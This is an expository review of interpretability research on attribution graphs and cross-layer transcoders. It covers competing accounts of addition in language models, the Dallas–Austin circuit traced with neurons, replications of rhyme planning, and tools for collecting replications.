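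A table for final digits needs up to 100 entries, one for each ordered pair. Ameisen and colleagues argued that some such step is necessary, even if it seems wasteful. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above zero. If the two numbers contribute separately, the totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must add up to the same amount as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because each pair of sums uses the same four numbers in the same positions. A feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so no feature can detect "the answer is 5" in one step. The model needs an intermediate step, and the transcoder learned the lookup features for that purpose.

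The same restriction applies to neurons, so the helix account also needs an intermediate step. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate that step, but the lookup features may be how the transcoder represents it. If so, the two accounts partly describe different stages of the same calculation.

Ameisen and colleagues similarly called the two studies complementary in March 2025. They saw their features as high- and low-precision versions of the calculation on circles. However, some important features, such as one for answers beginning with 95, did not fit a description in terms of circles. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a study of addition in Llama 3 8B, instead presents algorithms and a "bag of heuristics" as opposing views.

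There is also evidence that the heuristics are not just a product of transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues pointed out that Yaniv Nikankin and co-authors had already found a similar collection of rules by studying individual neurons. Nikankin's group used the same three models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helix. The lookup features, though, were new with the CLT.

### What a sparse graph of one prompt leaves out

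In the August report, however, Lindsey and colleagues wrote that graphs of addition did not seem to recover the helix, and gave two general reasons why a graph can miss this kind of structure.

The simpler reason is that each graph covers a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues called graphs "execution traces", a programming term for a record of the steps a program took on one run. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Someone who saw only that graph could not tell whether the feature for 7 and 9 belonged to a table of 100 similar features or to a general rule. The Dallas graph likewise shows how the model found one capital but not how it stores facts about capitals. Researchers found the helix by looking at many numbers together, and Lindsey and colleagues suggested that future methods might merge graphs from several prompts.

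But this doesn't fully explain the conflict over addition. Ameisen and colleagues had plotted their features' activity and examined the connections between features over all 10,000 sums, and they still found lookup tables.

The other reason is that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures. Training rewards a transcoder for reproducing an MLP's output with few active features, but not for keeping similar inputs close together. For example, two coordinates can describe every point on the circle for final digits, but most points need both. A transcoder can instead learn ten features, one for each digit, and use only one at a time. Its output will be just as accurate, but a researcher won't be able to see from the list of active features that 7 lies between 6 and 8 or that 9 is next to 0. The same problem arose with InceptionV1's curve detectors, which may all be points on one continuous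 loop.

Some of the structure may remain. If the ten features reproduce the circle accurately, the directions they write in should also lie around a circle, in order. Researchers could check this in an existing transcoder. Finding a circle would suggest that the helix was present but not visible in the graphs. If there were no circle, the model might not use one, or the transcoder might have failed to capture it.

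The published accounts come from different models, so a direct test would apply both methods to the same one. For instance, researchers could trace 57 + 39 in GPT-J, then replace the helix part of the activation for 57 with the helix for 58, leaving the rest unchanged. If the lookup features depend on the helix, the feature for 7 and 9 should switch off and the one for 8 and 9 should switch on. If they don't change, they must depend on something outside the helix.

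Later studies have added to the evidence for circles but have not settled the question. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B also uses its ordinary base-10 addition for months, days and hours. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) gives the example of finding the month six months after August. August is month 8, so the model would add 8 and 6 to get 14, then convert that to February. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons that write to circles with particular periods, but cautioned that the mechanism might not exist in other models.

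*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that circular patterns in number representations are universal among language models, but that models trained from scratch to add can learn different strategies. When the answer is a single token, the representation they learn depends partly on chance and on the training algorithm. Haiku and GPT-J could therefore both represent numbers on circles and still add them differently.

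### A consensus about "bent"

The rhyme example has no earlier explanation to compare with the graphs. Lindsey and colleagues studied how a model produces a word that rhymes with "bent". They found the expected features for the "-ent" rhyme, but also features promoting words that end in "-nt", "-en" and "-es". On their own, these could lead to words that don't rhyme with "bent", such as "hunt", "ten" or "yes".

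One possibility is that the model does combine rough clues, which Lindsey and colleagues called a "consensus of heuristics". "Tent" has the right consonants for the first clue and the right vowel for the other two. If each feature gives some support to near matches, "tent" could get support from all of them, while "hunt" would get most of its support from one.

The alternative is feature splitting, in which a transcoder represents one of the model's concepts as several more specific features. Ameisen and colleagues had shown this with the word "during". They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with that word and found no feature that was active on all twelve, whereas a general "say 'during'" feature would have been. The features also seemed to become less general as the CLT grew, which suggests that the CLT caused at least some of the splitting.

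Splitting explains the "bent" example less well. A transcoder that splits an "-ent" feature should produce narrower versions of it, such as "-ent" in poetry or "-ent" at the end of a line. It is less obvious why one of the pieces should promote "-es". That slightly favours real heuristics, unless the researchers misunderstood the feature. Ameisen and colleagues made many such mistakes in their work on addition when they relied on text examples alone, and noticed them only because they could plot each feature's activity over every possible sum. Rhyme features can't be checked this way, because nobody has a complete list of situations that call for a rhyme.

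To decide between the explanations, researchers could trace many rhymes with transcoders of different sizes trained on the same model. If splitting explains the endings, the set of endings should change with transcoder size. Researchers would also need to suppress the "-en" and "-es" features and check whether correct rhymes become less likely, using other features of similar strength for comparison. If suppressing them reduces the probability of "tent" and "went" whichever transcoder supplied the features, the model probably relies on those clues. Lindsey and colleagues reported no such experiment and did not name the model in their example. It is unclear whether anyone has followed up on the example.

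### Leaving both accounts in print

In all three cases, the researchers reported the disagreement without trying to decide which explanation was right. For "greater than", they described Goodfire's features, noted that the picture was "somewhat different" from the 2023 circuit and gave a probable reason. For addition, they presented the helix alongside the lookup tables and used the mismatch to illustrate a limitation of their method. For rhyme, they gave both possible explanations and said it was not yet clear which was right.

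In the first case, the older explanation had someone to defend it, because Michael Hanna, who led the 2023 study, co-wrote this part of the report with Lewis of Goodfire and Ameisen of Anthropic. But Hanna also had a stake in the new method, as a developer of circuit-tracer. The section gives only the three authors' joint view, so readers can't tell whether Hanna changed his mind about the circuit, or whether he and Lewis ever disagreed.

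Kantamneni and Tegmark did not co-write the August report, and it contains no response from them. They might have objected that the graphs came from other models, or that they had already allowed for several methods working together. By contrast, in Distill's 2019 discussion of adversarial examples, each side could answer the other on the same page. The August report also doesn't mention that Ameisen and colleagues had called the two accounts of addition complementary five months earlier, so people who read only it may think the accounts conflict more than the researchers did at the time.

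Publishing the conflicts was still more useful than leaving them out, because it warned new users of the tools that a clean graph of one sum might not show how a model adds. Nanda and Lindsey also listed merging graphs among the report's open questions, but they did not assign the work to anyone. The report did not state what result would lead its authors to give up either account.

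## Checks by other groups, 2025–2026

It was hard to tell which oddities in Goodfire's greater-than graph came from GPT-2 and which from the transcoder. One way to separate them is to trace a familiar example without a transcoder, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did for the question about Dallas in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. All four authors work at Transluce, a research organisation that was not part of the August 2025 report, and two are also at Stanford.

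### Dallas and Austin without a transcoder

Arora and colleagues suspected that earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features had put neurons at a disadvantage. An MLP calculates thousands of neuron activations and then mixes them into its output. Earlier comparisons had used the mixed output, while Arora's group used the activations themselves.

They also changed how they estimated each neuron's importance. The usual method, integrated gradients, raises an activation in small steps and averages the effects. Their method, RelP, freezes the attention patterns, the normalisation and part of each neuron's response, then multiplies the neuron's activation by the rate at which the output changes with it. The result needs correcting because each neuron in Llama multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. In the simplest case, f(x) = x², an input of 3 gives an output of 9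 and a slope of 6. Multiplying 3 by 6 gives 18, twice the true output, so RelP halves the result.

They first tested the method on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types and tested them on 40 others. To find out whether a circuit was sufficient, they set everything outside it to its average activation and calculated

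faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)].

Here m is the strength of the preference for the right verb, C is the circuit, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything set to its average. If m were 4.6 for the circuit, 5 for the full model and 1 for ∅, the circuit's faithfulness would be (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. They then set only the circuit to its average and left the rest of the model unchanged. That score should be close to zero, because otherwise another part of the model can do the same job.

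About 200 neurons gave a nearly perfect result on both tests. Circuits built from neurons were about 100 times smaller than those built from MLP outputs and, with RelP, about as small as those built from sparse-autoencoder features. Results on two Gemma 2 models were similar. The group did not train a CLT for comparison.

For the Dallas question, they used the chat version of the same Llama model. The program found 257 influential neurons, and the researchers picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activations in any group except "state" changed the model's most likely answer. For example, when they suppressed the two Texas neurons, the model named the capital of another state. On most of 50 similar questions, rescaling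 a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

This is good evidence that transcoders did not create the Texas step. It is weaker evidence for the other details of Anthropic's graph, because the researchers knew which six groups to look for and left more than 90% of the influential neurons out of their diagram. Some labels are also imprecise. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and a "say Austin" neuron promotes words ending in "un". The steering results depend less on the labels, although the researchers chose a separate steering strength for each group.

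Arora and colleagues criticised Ameisen's group for not comparing its CLTs with neurons traced by the same gradient-based method. Neurons need no extra training and leave no error nodes, so they make a sensible baseline. But Arora's group needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness in the agreement task, and it acknowledged that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

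### Attention in the Dallas graph

Neither RelP nor Anthropic's method explains the attention patterns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, also notes this limitation. The research group OpenMOSS has tried to address it with "complete replacement models", which use sparse, interpretable components for both attention and the MLPs.

Neuronpedia added these models to its graph tool in April 2026, according to *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026). In the graphs, triangles represent attention components and circles represent transcoder features. The announcement includes a new graph of the Dallas prompt for Qwen3-1.7B.

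In the new graph, readers can select a triangle that carried information from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt and see which features at those two positions, individually and in pairs, contributed most to the model's attention to "Dallas". This could show, for example, whether the model attended to "Dallas" because a feature at the end of the prompt directed attention to place names.

Lin and colleagues show the Dallas graph but do not interpret it or report any interventions on it. Their work therefore adds a way to investigate attention, but they have not yet published an answer. A harder test would be whether the missing influence of "National" appears for the prompt about the National Digital Analytics Group.

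### Does a model plan its rhymes?

Outside groups have worked most on Anthropic's claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes. Lindsey, Gurnee and their co-authors gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the line break, before the model wrote that line. When they suppressed these features and added one for "green", the ending changed only if they did so at the line break. In a test on 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

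A model could plan a rhyme in advance or improvise it, choosing the word only when it reaches the end of the line. Four studies in 2026 tried to distinguish planning from improvising in open models.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method than transcoders. They averaged a model's activations over many lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference while the model read a new poem. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used transcoders and the circuit-tracer library. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) copied activations from a poem with a different rhyme. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) came closest to Anthropic's experiment by suppressing and adding CLT features at one position at a time.

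| Study | Open models tested | Where a change redirected the rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters | Last word of the first line in all models; line break clearly only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion | End of the first line, mainly in the 8- and 14-billion models |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, up to 70 billion | Line break only in Gemma 3 27B; last word of the first line in the others |
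| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion | Next to the rhyming word itself |

Two of the studies involved authors of the August report: Hanna and Ameisen themselves, and Maar's co-authors Neel Nanda and Callum McDougall.

Ma and Rui found that a model's activations can contain information about a rhyme without the model relying on it. They trained simple classifiers to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break. In the largest model of each family, these clearly outperformed classifiers trained on the next position. But when the researchers replaced the activations at the line break, the rhyme changed only in Gemma 3 27B. Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B also had the information there, but they relied on the last word of the first line instead.

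In Gemma 3 27B, the last word controls the rhyme in the early layers, and the line break controls it from around layer 30. Replacing the line break's activations at layer 33 with those from another poem produced that poem's rhyme 63% of the time. The researchers traced most of this effect to five attention heads. They used only five pairs of prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 78%. But Maar and colleagues also found that the line break mattered in this model.

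Size alone does not explain the difference. Maar and colleagues report that Gemma 2 9B makes clear use of the line break, while Ma and Rui report that the 70-billion-parameter Llama does not.

### What counts as planning

Maar's group and Hanna and Ameisen both count a model as planning only if it represents the coming rhyme and also does "backward planning", meaning it chooses the words before the rhyme to prepare for it. The two teams tested for backward planning differently and reached different conclusions.

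Maar and colleagues showed a model the second line it had written for a poem, without the first line or the last word of the second, and asked it to supply the missing word. If the model had written "enduring every" to prepare for "trick", it should choose a word with that rhyme more often than chance. Every model did so. For lines written after the researchers had steered a model towards a new rhyme, the model chose a word with the new rhyme almost as reliably. They concluded that planning is universal in models with at least one billion parameters.

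Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, and about 40% of the larger models' couplets then had the new rhyme. For comparison, Qwen-3 14B normally rhymes about 60% of the time. They then had the model finish the second line from either its original words or the words it had written after the change, both cut off before the rhyme, while they kept steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases. The altered words apparently did not make the new rhyme easier to reach, so Hanna and Ameisen concluded that even the larger Qwen models seldom plan far ahead.

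The continued steering could have hidden a small contribution from the earlier words. Maar's test avoids this problem, but it can't show how much the preparation matters when the first line is present. Running both tests on the same Qwen model and the same couplets would help explain the conflict. The two groups were in contact, and each thanked members of the other in its acknowledgements. Maar's paper describes the findings as consistent in showing that planning is weaker in small models, but neither paper's main text explains why the backward tests disagree.

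The evidence for planning is better over a shorter distance. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". Qwen-3 14B chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time in such sentences, but did worse when Hanna and Ameisen switched off the features for the planned noun. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, multiplying those features by five corrected many mistakes, while multiplying random features did not help.

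### A result that did not come back

Jacopin's study is the most detailed failed replication of the rhyme finding. He worked on one consumer graphics card with CLTs that other people had published. He checked his software against circuit-tracer, and the activations of all 90 features he compared matched to within about one part in a million. He did not compare the edges of a graph. The groups that wrote tracing programs in 2025 had published no such check against another program.

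He could not compute attribution graphs for these CLTs on his hardware, so he searched for features that directly promote rhyming words. He then suppressed and added features at each position in the prompt. These changes had an effect only at a position next to the rhyming word, not at the line break. The word promoted by the added features became a likely answer in two of his seven setups, reaching a probability of 48% in Gemma 2 2B and 85% in Llama 3.2 1B.

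These prompts stopped just before the rhyming word, which left the models nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore had them write the whole last line and made the same change at the line break before it. In one Gemma setup, the added word "around" became the first word in 703 of 720 lines. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which keeps the poem's original rhyme.

He might still have chosen the wrong features, so he ran a test that didn't need a transcoder. He took pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line and copied the line break's activations at every layer from one poem to the other. Only 11 of 1,260 lines took the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 of 1,260 when he changed nothing. The test could detect a rate of 1.4%, so the line break has little or no control over the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B.

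The last word of the earlier line was still available to the small models, so this result doesn't show that they ignore the rhyme until the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen found a circuit in the larger Qwen models that would produce a similar result. In that circuit, features that detect the approaching end of a line cause the model to retrieve the rhyme from the earlier line.

Jacopin also corrected his own work. His software for an earlier paper had read activations from the wrong point in the network, which made three rhyme features in Gemma appear active. At the correct point, their activations were zero. In the new experiment, steering appeared to increase the number of lines with the target rhyme from 21 to 38, but his original measure included lines that only repeated the inserted word. When he excluded all lines containing that word, the count was 17 without steering and 0 with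 it. He made this recount after seeing the data and labelled it exploratory.

Three anonymous reviewers for an interpretability workshop pointed out that his first test of whole lines was too small, because with 20 lines per condition it could have missed an effect of almost 40%. He repeated it with hundreds of lines. After the reviews, he also withdrew his claim that the models improvise and now says only that he did not recover the planning mechanism. In both cases he told readers what the earlier version had said, which most acknowledgements in the Distill thread did not do.

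Jacopin ended by asking for the smallest model in which all of Anthropic's result can be replicated, including features for the planned word at the line break. Ma and Rui had reported four months earlier that Gemma 3 27B uses the line break, which makes that model an obvious candidate, but he does not cite their paper.

### A reward for skipping steps

Jacopin could not examine Claude's CLT, so he could not check whether it described the model's planning accurately. Other researchers have used artificial networks to study when CLTs misdescribe a computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, used a toy network that computes logical functions, so its true circuit was known. A CLT could replace a chain of several steps with a set of one-step circuits that produced the same output.

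If one layer computes whether A and B are both present, and the next combines that result with C, a faithful CLT would need two active features when all three are present. But the penalty on active features favours learning a single feature for "A, B and C" that supplies both layers' outputs. The resulting graph would predict the right answer but omit the second layer's use of the first layer's result.

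Georg Lange, one of the researchers, argued in an online discussion with readers that a one-layer CLT could not be faithful to the toy network, however well it performed, because the real circuit has two separate steps. He liked the idea of testing CLTs on inputs unlike their training data and thought it might work for real language models. But he did not think that passing such a test would prove a circuit faithful, because two programs can multiply any pair of numbers correctly by different methods, such as repeated addition and the method taught in school.

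Anthropic had raised a related concern in the Transformer Circuits Thread. A network can calculate the absolute value of x with two neurons, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but a transcoder trained on it can reproduce its outputs by a different mechanism. For instance, if one number appears very often in the training data, it can be more efficient for the transcoder to have a separate feature for that number.

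How often this happens in language models is uncertain. The CLT researchers reported only preliminary evidence that CLTs and PLTs sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. Michael Hanna and Anthropic's Joshua Batson gave them feedback, so developers of the tools knew about the criticism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists the effect of training data on CLT circuits as an open question.

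In the Dallas example, this kind of error would tend to remove the Texas step, not add a false one. The direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" is more suspect, at least in a graph made with a CLT. Tracing the prompt in the same model with both a CLT and neurons would help show whether that path is real.

### Collecting the replications

Results on rhyme planning are spread across conference papers, a workshop paper and a preprint, so researchers can easily miss one. In April 2026, Neuronpedia launched a public beta of Interpretability Explorer, a map of papers, tools and replications grouped by topic. Anyone can add entries, including blog posts, notebooks and datasets, and each entry has its own link. Lin and colleagues wrote that people often asked them whether anyone had replicated a particular paper.

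Jacopin could have found Ma and Rui's study through the Explorer if someone had added it. But listing a replication doesn't show that it is sound. The announcement mentions editors who were filling out the map, but it doesn't state whether they check the results of the work they list.

The same announcement introduced MechInterp-Replication, software by Zach Goldfine that lets a coding agent do much of the work. A user tells an agent such as Claude Code or Codex which paper to replicate and on which model. The agent runs the experiments and submits the results as a pull request, a proposed change to the project's files that its maintainer can accept or reject. Small models can run on a laptop, so people without access to a computing cluster can contribute.

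Goldfine, who was learning interpretability research through an online curriculum, used it for a draft replication of an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts by Sofroniew and colleagues. He tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with one to nine billion parameters. The announcement includes a table of results and links to a "replication review", but it does not give the review's verdict or identify the reviewer. Goldfine wrote the software, ran the replication and asked others for feedback, so the announcement alone is not evidence of an independent check.

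Testing six models can show whether a finding depends on one of them, but it won't reveal a mistake that the agent makes in all six. Jacopin's error is an example, because software that reads activations from the wrong place can still produce complete and plausible tables. Lin and colleagues hoped that future versions would include code for quick re-runs and comparisons with human replications. Such comparisons would help show how often the agents make mistakes.

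Neuronpedia planned to add replications made with Goldfine's software to its *Interpretability Explorer*. In December 2026, it still labelled the Explorer a beta and invited contributions.
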